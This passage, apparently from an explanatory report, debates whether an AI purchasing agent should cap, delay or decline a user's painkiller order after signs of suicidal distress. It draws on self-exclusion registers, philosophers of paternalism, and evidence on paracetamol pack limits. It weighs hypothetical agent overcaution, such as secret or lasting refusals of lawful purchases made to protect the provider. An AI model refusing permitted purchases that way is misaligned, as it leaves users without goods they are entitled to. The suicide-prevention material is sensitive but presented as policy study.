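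Washington's waiver is easier to withdraw. HIPRC's *Voluntary Do-Not-Sell*, a guide from injury researchers in the state, explains that people file the waiver with a county clerk and can withdraw it after a week. Filers can also name a relative or a mental health professional for the clerk to contact if the filer tries to buy a gun while the waiver is in force, according to a summary by the Washington State Legislature. Nobody may make the waiver a condition of a job, benefit or service.

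Very few people joined the registers in the early years. Bearing Arms (2025), a gun-rights news site, reported that the Virginia police had counted 24 names in August 2022. Bearing Arms (2022) reported five in Utah after 14 months. The site opposes many gun laws and the figures are old, but enrollment would have to have grown enormously since then for either register to be widely used.

People not knowing about the registers may explain part of this. *Mitigating Firearm Suicide with Trusted Messengers in Health Care* (Ulrich and Devaney, 2025) discusses a survey in which more than 90% of psychiatrists had not heard of Virginia's law, though more than 80% agreed that it was a useful way to prevent suicide. Bearing Arms cites a survey in which about 56% of gun owners supported the idea.

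With so few names, researchers could hardly detect any effect on deaths. McInnis and colleagues ask whether a register that people can leave amounts to a waiting period. If it does, a 2023 review by the research organisation RAND, cited by Purtle and colleagues, is relevant. It found moderate evidence that waiting periods for all gun buyers prevent firearm suicides, and limited evidence that they affect the total number of suicides.

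Gambling self-exclusion has attracted far more people. In Great Britain, hundreds of thousands have registered with GAMSTOP, a free service that blocks them from all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. They cannot cancel early, and when the period ends, the block continues until they ask to have it lifted and wait another 24 hours. In evaluations of self-exclusion from various countries, which rely heavily on participants' own accounts, many participants say they gamble less. But some go on gambling elsewhere, and most people with a gambling problem never enrol.

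Several British banks also let customers block gambling payments. A customer switches on the block in the bank's app, and the bank declines payments to merchants coded as gambling businesses. Switching it off takes longer, often a day or two, and some banks ask the customer to speak to staff first. Customers generally report that the blocks help, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar people who had no block.

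Gamblers have an advantage over Ruth here because they lose money repeatedly, and many come to recognise the pattern and want to stop it. A suicidal crisis may be a person's first, and even someone who has been through one may not want to plan for another.

### What an equivalent setting in an agent would look like

Much of the technology for letting buyers set limits in their agents may soon exist, since OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases within limits on spending, categories and time. Ruth could tell her agent in March never to buy certain products for her, or to buy them only after a two-day wait. That rule would then apply to the order she placed in November.

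The setting could be more precise than a bank's block, because the agent sees each item in the basket. A full list of the items covered would be dangerous to give anyone, so when Ruth signs up, the provider would have to let her choose among broad categories, such as medicines.

The setting should take effect immediately, but removing it should take time. If Ruth could remove it with one tap, it would fail when she most needed it. The delay could be a week, as in Washington, or 21 days, as in Virginia, but those states' rules are for guns, and three weeks is a long time to go without an agent's help buying headache tablets. Ruth could choose the delay herself when she signs up, perhaps two days for medicines and a month for products she never expects to need.

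When the agent declines an order, it should remind Ruth that she made the rule and offer help. It could also tell her sister, if Ruth had asked for that in advance. Messaging a relative is a serious step when a company decides to do it, but much less so when Ruth wrote the instruction and chose the recipient.

A provider, or anyone who got into her account, might infer from such a setting that she had been suicidal, even without reading her conversations. Virginia makes it a crime to ask whether a person is on its list for any purpose except checking whether they may have a gun, but no such law covers a private company's settings menu. A general page of purchase limits that also covered alcohol, gambling and late-night spending would reveal less, because people would use it for many reasons.

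Finally, the setting would apply to only one agent unless providers agreed to share it. GAMSTOP became much more useful once British regulators required every licensed gambling website to take part. A shared register for purchasing agents would also have to be mandatory for providers, and it would need the privacy rules that the gun registers have.

### Whether these limits burden too many people and reach too few

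A rule for all buyers inconveniences many people who are in no danger. Someone with chronic pain may need more than the cap allows. A disabled person who relies on an agent for shopping cannot go to the corner shop instead, so a rule that delays most users by a few minutes could burden that person much more.

Defenders of such rules reply that the burdens are often smaller than predicted. *Bans of WHO Class I Pesticides in Bangladesh* covers both farming and suicide, and its title describes the result as "suicide prevention without hampering agricultural output". There were about 35,000 fewer pesticide suicides between 2001 and 2014 than expected from earlier trends. Suicides by another method rose by 20%, but the rate of all unnatural deaths fell by a quarter.

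That reply is strong for products with good substitutes. It is less convincing for painkillers, where the burden would depend on how low the cap was and how easily people who genuinely need more could get an exception. A refusal to buy any medicines, like Google's exclusion of them from its protocol checkout, burdens people who cannot get to a shop more than a cap would.

The objection to precommitment is that the people in most danger may never sign up. Ulrich and Devaney acknowledge that it relies on people recognising their own risk, and early figures from Virginia and Utah suggest few do, or few have heard of the registers. Supporters can answer that a setting inside an agent would be much easier to find than a form at a county clerk's office. A provider could offer it to every new user, and a doctor could suggest it to a patient recovering from a crisis.

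A provider could go further and switch the setting on for everyone, letting users remove it after a delay. This would give many more people some protection, because most people leave default settings alone. But Ruth would no longer have chosen the limit herself, and the provider would need to defend it as a rule for all buyers.

Neither kind of limit fully answers the argument about the neighbour who fetches Ruth's shopping. If Ruth has said plainly that she is thinking of ending her life, a cap of one pack may still let the agent deliver something dangerous the next day, as it would for anyone else. Supporters can accept this risk on the grounds that general limits will protect more people, including those who say nothing, but in Ruth's case they would be accepting it even though the agent's provider had been told.

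## The case for leaving lawful purchases to the buyer

Some people would have the agent ask Ruth how she is, give her a way to reach a crisis line, and then buy the painkiller. They think holding it back would be paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. They object to letting anyone else decide which lawful purchases an adult may make. People can hold this view without believing that suicide is ever a good choice, and many of them would do a great deal to talk someone out of it.

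### Mill's unsafe bridge

The best-known source for this view is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that people do not have to answer to society for actions that affect only their own interests. Others may only advise, persuade or avoid them. Dworkin's *Paternalism* starts from Mill's principle that society may restrict a person's liberty only for "self-protection".

Mill used the sale of poisons as a test case. He thought that restrictions wronged the buyer more than the seller, because a rule that stops a criminal also stops people who want the product for useful purposes. He accepted warning labels, since any buyer would want to know that a product was dangerous, but opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale. He also suggested that sellers could ask what the product was for, as an agent might ask Ruth, and record the answer. But he wanted the record to help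 catch people who poisoned others, so his suggestion is weak support for questioning Ruth for her own sake.

Mill's example of the bridge is more useful. If someone starts to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, Mill said that anyone may seize him and turn him back, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If there is only a risk of harm, others should warn him and then let him decide. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone "in some state of excitement or absorption" that keeps them from thinking properly.

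The main example doesn't fit Ruth well. The traveller lacks a fact that a warning would supply, but Ruth knows what painkillers are, and if she is in danger, a label will not change that. Any case for holding back her order must rest on the exception for people who cannot think properly. That exception could cover an acute crisis, but only while the crisis lasts, so it supports asking a question and perhaps a short pause, but not a lasting ban.

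Mill also argued that people should not be allowed to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up permanently. Someone could argue that suicide does the same. Mill did not draw that conclusion, and it would justify much more than delaying a purchase by a day.

### Feinberg's test of a voluntary choice

*Harm to Self* (Feinberg, 1986) developed ideas like these into a theory of when the law may protect people from themselves. Hard paternalism protects competent adults even from fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalism interferes only when a choice is substantially involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Feinberg reasoned that a choice made in ignorance, under pressure or in great turmoil is not really the person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the distinction to the bridge. If the traveller knows the danger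 and wants to die, a soft paternalist must let him cross, while a hard paternalist may sometimes still stop him.

Feinberg held that the more serious, probable and hard to undo a harm is, the more voluntary the choice to risk it must be. Death cannot be undone, so he applied a strict standard to any choice to die. But he did not think that wanting to die by itself proved a choice involuntary, because people's reasons vary too much. The possible loss justifies a check. In an earlier lecture, *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Feinberg (1977) said that others must not prevent such a choice "except for the purpose of determining whether that choice is genuinely voluntary".

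Many suicidal crises would fail his test because the person's choice is hardly settled. These crises are often short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide notes that the final decision is often impulsive, and *A Standard Protocol for the Clinical Management of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* adds that people often decide with very little planning. The entry also notes that many people are ambivalent and hope someone will step in. Depression can make present suffering so absorbing that people don't think about a better future.

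According to the encyclopedia entry, most suicidal people show no general irrationality, and having a mental illness does not make someone incompetent to decide. Feinberg thought that even a severely depressed person might reason well, and that the way to find out was to talk to them.

An agent is poorly placed to judge whether Ruth's choice is voluntary. It can question her, but few people would trust software to decide that about an adult from a short chat. Waiting is a cruder test, but it doesn't require the agent to judge her mind. If she no longer wants the item the next day, her choice was not settled. A short delay is therefore defensible on Feinberg's terms, but restarting it each time she asks amounts to a ban.

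### Szasz and the right to be left alone

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz rejected even the check. In *Self-Ownership or Suicide Prevention?* (2004), an essay for the libertarian foundation FEE, he argued that people own themselves, so the state has no right to stop them by force from ending their lives. He was writing mainly about psychiatrists who detain patients in hospital. He wrote that a plumber owes customers the work they asked for and he agreed to do, while a psychiatrist must also protect customers from themselves, even by taking away their liberty. Szasz objected to this extra duty, and he would presumably have wanted Ruth's agent to behave like the plumber.

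Szasz also claimed there was no evidence that suicide prevention works. The studies of pesticide bans are evidence against this, but his main argument doesn't depend on the claim, since a right to be left alone would hold even if interference saved lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two problems with self-ownership, that it is hard to say how people came to own their bodies and that owners may still have a duty not to use their property in ways that harm others, such as their families.

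Declining an order is much milder than detaining someone, which is a bigger difficulty for this view. The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes a right against interference, which libertarians typically defend, from a right to other people's help. Ruth may have the first right without being entitled to have a company run her errand. If she told the agent outright that she wanted the painkiller to end her life, the agent could refuse to buy it without violating her right against interference.

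*A Right Not to Be Stabilized in an Emergency?* argues that doctors sometimes wrong people by treating them over their objection after a suicide attempt, because forced treatment invades their bodies. It also acknowledges that emergency staff usually cannot find out whether such a patient is able to decide. The argument does not carry over to purchasing agents, because delaying a parcel does not invade anyone's body.

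Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, notes that Feinberg's strict rule applied to criminal law. Feinberg was willing to let governments tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, and a one-day delay is closer to a tax than to a prison sentence. Arneson goes further, arguing that a right against paternalism can matter a great deal without being absolute, and that insisting on it would be "fanaticism" when the person has an enormous amount to lose and the interference is slight.

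Both replies are weaker for people who rely on an agent for their shopping. If the few companies that run most agents all adopted the same rule, it would work much like a law, except that no legislature would have passed it and Ruth might have nowhere to appeal.

### Whose side the agent is on

Even if Ruth has no general right to a company's help, she may have a claim on her own agent, because it spends her money as she instructs. If it holds back part of her order, she may well ask whom it works for. That has been a fair question since *Scott*, because a provider worried about lawsuits protects itself by refusing, which leaves Ruth with her headache.

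But loyalty involves more than following instructions. The neighbour who asks how Ruth is before he fetches her shopping is not being disloyal, though he would be if he lied that the shop had run out. Loyalty therefore rules out secret refusals more clearly than it rules out questions or a short delay that the agent explains.

It is less clear what the agent should do if Ruth answers that she is fine and wants the painkiller. If she had made only her original remark, a loyal neighbour would probably buy it. If she had told him that she was thinking of ending her life, he might reasonably want to wait a day, and tell her so.

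### When distress counts against what people say

Many former psychiatric patients, some of whom call themselves survivors of psychiatry, say that once they have a record of distress, other people use it to discount whatever they want. They say that others treat accepting help as insight into their illness and refusing it as another symptom. Disability-rights writers make a related argument and often cite Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others.

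Szasz, a psychiatrist rather than a patient, agreed in FEE's *The Medicalization of Suicide* (2010) that people who use mental health services are believed when they praise the system and dismissed when they criticise it.

Feinberg found the same circular reasoning in Brian Clark's play *Whose Life Is It Anyway?* A sculptor, paralysed in a car accident, asks to leave hospital, though he would die without its treatment. His doctor takes the request as proof that depression has damaged his judgement. When a colleague objects, the doctor replies that someone so intelligent would never calmly choose to die, so he must be unbalanced. By this reasoning, nothing the sculptor says can count in his favour. Feinberg proposed testing how well people reason without treating what they ask for as the evidence.

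Some disability campaigners would object to the story itself. They argue that audiences too readily accept a paralysed man's wish to die, but would rush to help anyone else who said the same. An agent that weighed its users' reasons could both disbelieve people with depression and agree too quickly with disabled people, so it would do better not to judge reasons at all.

Ruth could face the same problem with an ordinary headache. Suppose the agent asks about Tuesday, she says she has a headache, and the agent decides that someone in danger would say that too. No answer could have helped her, so asking was pointless. To avoid this, the rule needs a fixed time limit, such as a day or two, after which Tuesday's message stops affecting her orders whatever she has said in the meantime. People who want agents to hold back risky purchases can accept such a limit, but only if they also accept that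 someone still in danger could wait it out.

### What a wrongful refusal costs

Mistakenly refusing to buy painkillers can leave someone in pain. *Methods of Suicide Used by People With Cancer* warns that restricting cancer or psychiatric medicines could increase pain, anxiety or depression, or reduce people's autonomy, and so might raise the risk of suicide. This warning is about particular patients and their treatment, and does not show that delaying a headache tablet would have the same effect. But many people with long-term pain have days when they tell an assistant that they can't go on, so a rule based on signs of distress would affect them more often than most people.

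A cap on quantity would usually do less harm here than a delay, though it would also protect less. One pack is enough for Ruth's headache, and she could get it with the bread. People with a chronic illness should not have to argue for an exception on every bad day.

A refusal can also hurt the buyer by revealing what the agent suspects. Ruth never mentioned suicide, so if the agent declines to buy her painkiller, she may feel accused, or ashamed of having said anything. The agent could reduce this harm by asking every buyer of a listed item the same question, but people soon learn to tap through questions that everyone gets. It could also explain its reason, say that it may well be wrong, and tell her when the hold will end. Some users would still reasonably object.

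### Whether people would stop confiding

Ruth might also say less next time. Szasz quoted an email from a doctoral student who had told their parents about feeling suicidal. The parents called the police, who took the student away in handcuffs. After talking to the student for about ten minutes, a psychiatrist decided to commit them to a psychiatric ward. The student left after five days, more depressed than before. The email shows what people may fear when they decide whether to tell anyone, though one email to a well-known critic of psychiatry cannot show how often this happens. Ruth may not know that her assistant would do no more than delay an order.

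If an assistant holds back purchases after signs of distress, some people may stop confiding in it, and those conversations may themselves save lives. Among people in danger who would confide if there were no holds, let *t* be the proportion of deaths that the assistant prevents by talking to them and pointing them to help. Let *h* be the further proportion it prevents by holding back purchases, and *q* the proportion of people who stop confiding because of the holds. If those who stop confiding get no benefit from either measure, the holds save lives overall only when (1 − *q*)(*t* + *h*) > *t*, or equivalently when *q* < *h* / (*t* + *h*).

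Suppose, for illustration, that talking prevents 4% of the deaths and holds prevent another 1%. Holds would then do more harm than good if more than a fifth of these people stopped confiding because of them. If holds also prevented 4%, that threshold would rise to half. The risk of net harm is therefore greatest when holds add little to what the conversation already does. A provider can lower the risk by keeping holds rare and short, and by explaining them before anyone is in a crisis.

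### Which responses are paternalistic

Most of the agent's possible responses are soft or hard paternalism depending on how it carries them out.

| Response to Ruth's order | How the distinction applies |
|---|---|
| Complete the order | Neither soft nor hard paternalism. |
| Ask and offer help | Neither, if the order goes ahead whatever she answers. If it has to wait for her answer, this is a very mild form of soft paternalism. |
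| Cap the quantity | Soft, if the cap follows signs of distress and soon ends. |
| Delay | Soft, if the delay has a fixed end and Ruth can then confirm the order. Hard, if every new request restarts it. |
| Decline | Hard, if the aim is to stop her even when her choice is informed and voluntary. Neither, if the provider simply wants no part in a possible death. |
| Involve another person | Neither, if she chose the person and agreed to this in advance. Soft, if a pharmacist checks how she is before the sale. Hard, if others go on overriding her once her choice is clearly voluntary. |

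A permanent cap for every buyer is harder to classify because it restricts different buyers for different reasons. It limits Ruth, who has a headache, in order to protect other people, so in her case it is not really paternalism. It is hard paternalism when the buyer's choice is informed, voluntary and dangerous only to herself. Calling the cap paternalistic therefore doesn't settle whether it is fair.

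The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in a book chapter that others may not override the ends a person rationally chooses, but may interfere when the person pursues those ends irrationally. In a later post, *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, 2025), he accepts for the sake of argument that paternalism can be justified, and asks whether it meets three conditions in practice. The person must be likely to attempt suicide. The measure must work, and work better than one the person agrees to. It must also leave the person better off over their whole life.

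A one-day hold meets the last condition far more easily than the forced hospital stays that Cholbi discusses, which can make people lose jobs and friendships. His evidence on effectiveness comes mostly from clinical treatments such as drugs and talking therapies, so it has little bearing on delaying purchases. The first condition is the hardest to meet, because signs of distress are much more common than suicide attempts.

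Cholbi prefers measures that people consent to, and an agent could easily seek consent by asking Ruth whether she would like it to wait until tomorrow to buy the painkiller. If she agrees, the agent can delay the purchase without paternalism. If she is ambivalent, as many people in a crisis are, she may welcome the offer.

### What people who have been through it say

Studies of people with lived experience mostly concern clinics and families, so they are only indirect evidence about purchasing agents. In *Lethal Means Counseling for Suicidal Adults in the Emergency Department*, Siry, Knoepke and colleagues (2021) drew on interviews with adults who had been suicidal or had a relative who had been, to learn how clinicians should talk to someone in an acute crisis about reducing access to lethal means. In this counselling, the person stays in the conversation and can agree to a plan. According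 to *A Standard Protocol for the Clinical Management of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior*, several randomised trials found that such counselling led to lasting improvements in safety when clinicians gave it to people at risk or to the parents of young people at risk.

Imposing restrictions on someone can strain the relationship. *Dealing with the directive to restrict access to lethal means* (Cohen Ben Simon, Gvion and Daches, 2025) reports interviews with 12 Israeli parents whom professionals had told to restrict such access for their children, aged 12 to 21. The parents described constant anxiety, helplessness and a loss of trust. This was a small study of parents, and Ruth is an adult whose assistant is not her parent. But if trust suffers even within families, a company has reason to be careful about imposing restrictions.

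The same interviews also give some support to limits outside the home. In *What parents tell us about the complex reality of lethal means restriction*, a commentary on the interviews, Kritzik, Klimes-Dougan and Cullen (2025) called for better training for professionals and for wider policies that would take some of the burden off parents. A limit in a shop or a purchasing agent might ease that burden, especially if it applied to everyone and nobody in the family had to enforce it.

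### What would change people's minds

Szasz's argument was about rights, so no study of outcomes would have persuaded him. He might have accepted a delay that the buyer had consented to. If Ruth had asked her agent in advance to hold certain orders after a bad night, the agent would be following her instructions by holding them.

Someone who follows Feinberg would want evidence about people's state of mind when they place the order. If most people in a crisis dropped the purchase after a day's delay, that would suggest their choices had not been settled. Their later gratitude would matter less because, as Arneson explains, on Feinberg's view a person's later approval does not justify overriding a voluntary choice. Arneson gives more weight to how people's lives turn out, so he could take their gratitude more seriously.

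People who want agents to hold back purchases should reconsider if users begin to hide their distress, or if many people whose orders are held go without medicine they need. A provider could check for the first problem by introducing holds for some users before others, telling the first group about the change, and comparing how often each group mentions struggling. To check for the second, it would have to ask the people whose orders it held, including those who only wanted something for a headache.

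## Do smaller packs reduce deaths?

A cap on quantity has one of the longest records of any restriction an agent could put on Ruth's order, because several governments have limited how much of an ordinary painkiller one pack may contain. Researchers have studied the United Kingdom's law of September 1998 most closely. It mainly targeted paracetamol (called acetaminophen in North America), which can damage the liver in overdose.

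### What the 1998 law changed

Before September 16, 1998, British pharmacies could sell paracetamol in packs of any size, and other shops could sell packs of up to 24 tablets. The law then limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 elsewhere. According to *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007), the government restricted aspirin too, so that people would not switch to it. It also capped the total a shop could sell in one purchase, and agreed a lower voluntary limit with manufacturers and retailers.

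Hospital patients had told researchers that they often overdosed on impulse, using medicine already in the house. The law was therefore meant mainly to reduce the amount of medicine people kept at home. Someone who acted on impulse would have less within reach, and someone who went out to buy paracetamol would come home with less. Neither effect required a cashier to notice anything about the customer. The law was unlikely to stop overdoses altogether, and if it worked, it would do so mostly by making them less dangerous.

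Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (2004), in *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, found that the average pack of paracetamol shrank from 35 tablets to 24 between 1996–97 and 1998–99. But people bought more packs, and the total number of tablets sold rose from 520 million in 1996–97 to 580 million in 2001–02. If the law saved lives, it must have done so by changing how much people had at one time, because total sales did not fall.

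Deaths from paracetamol alone fell by 29% in the year after the law, compared with the two years before it, and stayed lower for the next two years. The researchers estimated that the law had prevented 118 paracetamol deaths in three years, and another 81 from aspirin and related painkillers. Hospitals also saw 15% fewer paracetamol overdoses in the first year, but that fall did not last.

### How researchers estimate deaths that did not happen

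Comparing deaths before and after a law can be misleading, because deaths may already have been rising or falling. An interrupted time series accounts for this by projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing it with the actual deaths. It is the usual method when a law applies to a whole country at once and leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

Suppose a country records 100, 102, 104, 106, 108 and 110 deaths in the six years before a pack-size limit. Deaths rose by two a year, so the projection continues at that rate.

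| Year | Deaths projected from the earlier trend | Deaths recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 112 | 90 | 22 |
| 8 | 114 | 88 | 26 |
| 9 | 116 | 86 | 30 |
| 10 | 118 | 84 | 34 |
| 11 | 120 | 82 | 38 |
| 12 | 122 | 80 | 42 |
| Total | 702 | 510 | 192 |

The estimate is 192 fewer deaths, or 27% of the 702 projected. It combines a sudden drop of 22 deaths in the first year, called a change in level, with a change in slope, from a rise of two a year to a fall of two. Researchers usually estimate both with one equation:

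*Y* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *dS* + *e*

*Y* is the number of deaths in year *t*, *a* sets the starting point and *b* is the trend before the law. *D* is 0 before the law and 1 after it, so *c* is the change in level. *S* counts the years since the first year under the law and is 0 until then, so *d* is the change in slope. *e* covers random variation, including the tendency of neighbouring years to resemble each other. In the example, *a* is 98, *b* is 2, *c* is −22 and *d* is −4.

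The estimated effect depends on how many deaths are projected without the limit. If deaths would have stopped rising anyway and stayed at 110 a year, the limit prevented 150 deaths, or 23%. Comparing the two six-year averages gives a 19% reduction. All three figures come from the same twelve annual death counts, and later data cannot show which projection was right because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law.

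### The estimated 43% fall

The most thorough evaluation of the British law, *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013), used this method to analyse deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to 2009, with 23 quarters before the law and 45 after it. It counted deaths in which paracetamol was the only drug and the coroner recorded either suicide or an open verdict. Coroners often return an open verdict when a death was probably self-inflicted but the evidence does not prove it.

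Both the level and the slope of the trend in deaths changed. There were on average 17 fewer deaths a quarter than expected from the earlier trend (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), a fall of about 43%. That makes 765 fewer deaths over 45 quarters, though the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 1,100. Including accidental poisonings, the estimate is 990. Under the more cautious assumption that deaths would not have kept rising without the law, the fall was 35%.

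The researchers then checked whether other deaths had changed in the same way. Deaths from poisoning with other drugs fell by 25%, but with no sudden change when the law took effect. Suicides by all methods also declined without a sudden change. Adjusting for either trend made little difference to the paracetamol estimate. Better hospital care might explain some of the fall in paracetamol deaths, but the researchers argued that care had improved gradually and so would not have caused a sudden drop.

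The results for liver transplants were weaker. Registrations for a transplant because of paracetamol fell by 61% against the projected trend, from about 18 a quarter to 7, even though hospitals widened the criteria for registering patients in 2005, which should have raised the number. But the fall was not statistically significant under the more cautious assumption, and the number of transplants carried out showed no clear change.

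The 61% describes only transplant registrations, but later writers have sometimes misreported it. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013), a longer account of the same research, applies it to transplants in its summary. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* (Ali, Radley and De Paoli, 2025) applies it to deaths as well.

The number of overdoses did not fall with the number of deaths. Gunnell and colleagues report that hospital visits in Oxford for non-fatal overdoses involving paracetamol averaged 567 a year from 1993 to 1998 and 602 a year from 1999 to 2009. This fits the law's aim, since people could overdose as often as before but with less medicine. The 2004 study had found fewer large overdoses after the law, which supports this explanation.

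### Whether deaths were already falling

Morgan and colleagues calculated that the paracetamol death rate in England and Wales peaked at 8.8 per million people in 1997, the year before the law, and fell to 5.3 by 2004. If the rate was already falling when the law took effect, the law may have reduced deaths by less than the estimated 43%.

A second invented series shows how a decline that starts before a law can make the method give a false result. Suppose deaths run 100, 104, 108, 112, 104 and 96 in the six years before the law. They fall by eight a year after year four, and the law doesn't change that, so there are 88 deaths in year seven. But a straight line through the first six years is almost flat and predicts about 102 deaths in year seven, so the analysis shows a sudden drop of 14.

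Defenders of the British law can argue that an early fall in deaths may have been due to the law, because manufacturers began changing packs in January 1998, before it took effect that September. Hawton and colleagues tested this in 2013 by moving the start date in their analysis nine months earlier. They still found a significant reduction in deaths over the whole period, but no longer found an immediate drop at the start date.

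Deaths would have fallen gradually, without a step, if smaller packs reached shops gradually during 1998, but also if the decline had an unrelated cause. The step was the researchers' best evidence against a general trend, so without it, the case for the law depends more on comparisons with other kinds of death.

### The dispute over comparison drugs

Morgan and colleagues made such comparisons in 2007 and drew a more sceptical conclusion. Using yearly data from 1993 to 2004, they found a clear step down of 2.69 per million in paracetamol deaths. They then divided the death rate for each of four comparison groups by the paracetamol rate. If the law had a specific effect on paracetamol deaths, these ratios should have changed when it came into force.

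The ratios for aspirin and antidepressants barely changed. Deaths from paracetamol, aspirin and antidepressants had fallen together, so the researchers found little evidence that the law had a specific effect on paracetamol deaths. Their other two comparisons were more favourable to the law than that conclusion implies. Paracetamol deaths dropped more sharply than suicides that did not involve drugs. They also dropped more sharply than deaths from combination medicines containing paracetamol, although deaths from those medicines declined faster afterwards.

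Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied in the same journal. They pointed out that aspirin was a poor comparison because the law restricted it too, so a similar fall in aspirin deaths could count as further evidence that the limits worked. Doctors had also changed which antidepressants they prescribed during those years, which could have reduced antidepressant deaths independently of the pack limits. Coroners' records did not always separate plain paracetamol from the combination medicines.

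They also objected to the statistical reasoning. Average paracetamol deaths had fallen from 212 a year before the law to 154 after it. Morgan and colleagues had not shown that this fall differed from those for aspirin and antidepressants, but this did not show that the law had no effect. Morgan and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that their data were precise enough to detect a fairly small difference.

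The reply is convincing about aspirin but only plausible about antidepressants, because Buckley and Gunnell did not estimate how much the change in prescribing mattered. The 2013 analysis is stronger on this point, because it compared paracetamol poisonings with all other drug poisonings combined and used 68 quarterly figures instead of 12 yearly ones. But Gunnell co-authored that analysis too, and Hawton's group had been reporting benefits from the law since its first years. The law probably prevented some deaths, though perhaps fewer than the 43% figure implies.

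### Weaker results in Scotland and Ireland

Scotland had the same law at the same time, but Buckley and Gunnell cite two Scottish studies that showed "no change whatsoever" in deaths. Scotland has about a tenth of the population of England and Wales, so it has fewer deaths to study and a modest effect would be easy to miss. Even so, nobody has given a good reason why the same limits would have worked in England and Wales but not in Scotland.

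Ireland went further in October 2001, limiting packs to 24 tablets in pharmacies and 12 elsewhere, and allowing shops to supply only one pack at a time. Calls to the national poisons centre suggested that overdoses became smaller in the first two years, according to *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol in the United Kingdom*.

The typical overdose did not differ significantly in size between England and Ireland, even though Ireland had smaller pack limits. Gunnell and colleagues compared 4,858 non-fatal overdoses treated at six English hospitals with 3,509 treated across Ireland between 2002 and 2007. Pack sizes did affect how much people took, because the amounts clustered around each country's limits. The lack of an overall difference may be due to different buying habits in the two countries, or Irish patients who had taken less may have been less likely to go to hospital.

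The same researchers interviewed 60 patients in Oxford who had taken larger overdoses. Of the 58 who answered, 52 said they would still have taken an overdose if the packs had been smaller. That is discouraging if the aim is to prevent overdoses, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous those overdoses would have been. The interviews also left out anyone who had died or had taken less because less was available.

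### What the overview of reviews found

The December 2025 overview by Steeg and colleagues, which reported favorably on pesticide bans, also covers pack sizes. The researchers searched four databases and screened 4,503 titles to find 20 reviews, which covered 179 separate studies in 32 countries. They did not combine the results into one figure because some reviews included the same studies, and they gave priority to the better and more recent reviews.

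Twelve of the reviews received a critically low grade, the lowest on a standard checklist. This grade means that a review had at least two critical weaknesses. The most common were that its researchers had not registered a plan in advance or had not listed the studies they excluded and why. Four of the 12, including the main one on paracetamol, appeared before or soon after the usual register for such plans opened. The grade is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not mean that a review's findings are wrong.

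The main paracetamol review, an earlier one by Morgan and a colleague, covered 12 UK studies. In five of the six that measured hospital admissions for self-poisoning, admissions fell by between 11% and 31% after the law. Only three studies measured deaths, with mixed results. The review concluded that limiting paracetamol might not be enough by itself. Steeg and colleagues note that a later review included newer studies linking pack limits to fewer deaths, though they rated that review critically low as well.

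The falls in admissions are less impressive when compared with the longer studies. Many of the early studies followed patients for only a year or two after the law, and in the 2004 study the fall in hospital visits had disappeared by the second year. A lasting fall in deaths would be worthwhile even if admissions fell only briefly. But the admissions figures cannot make up for the uncertainty about deaths, because the law may have reduced admissions only for a short time.

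### Denmark, Australia and the overdoses that continue

In 2013, Denmark limited packs of paracetamol sold without a prescription to as few as ten tablets, two years after setting a minimum age for buyers. Hospital admissions for poisoning with common painkillers immediately fell by 18.5%. Poisonings with blood-test signs of liver damage fell by 27%, and those with signs of liver failure by 40%. Smaller packs should reduce serious cases most, as happened here. However, admissions for poisoning with other medicines, including psychiatric drugs, fell by similar amounts. Something broader may therefore have been reducing every kind of poisoning, an objection that Hawton's group also faced in England.

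Comparisons between countries have provided little evidence on whether smaller packs reduce deaths. In a survey of poisons centres in 21 European countries, 14 countries had pack limits in pharmacies, but paracetamol accounted for a similar share of enquiries in countries with and without them. This is weak evidence against limits because enquiries include accidents and minor cases, and countries with a worse problem may be more likely to adopt limits.

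Australia's change is the most recent. Its medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), estimated that about 225 Australians a year went to hospital with liver injury from paracetamol overdose and that about 50 died. From February 1, 2025, it cut the largest pack in supermarkets and other general shops from 20 tablets to 16. The largest pack that pharmacies can sell without a pharmacist's supervision fell from 100 tablets to 50. Packs of up to 100 remain available under supervision because some people need regular pain relief. The TGA also encouraged, but did not require, shops to sell one pack at a time.

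There are no firm results yet. Chidiac, Buckley and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the changes were too recent for a full evaluation (*A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*). An earlier Australian restriction gives some reason for caution. Hunt (2023) reported in *Paracetamol poisonings in the spotlight* that poisonings with one type of paracetamol did not fall significantly after it became available only from a pharmacist. That rule changed who could sell the medicine, though, not the pack size.

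Overdoses remain common where pack sizes have been limited for decades. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* estimates that 36,000 people make about 50,000 hospital visits a year after paracetamol overdoses, not counting those that also involved other substances. In Scotland, Ali and colleagues found an average of about 5,800 admissions a year between 2010 and 2021, including accidental overdoses, with no sustained fall. Admissions ranged from 5,489 in 2010 to 6,368 in 2013.

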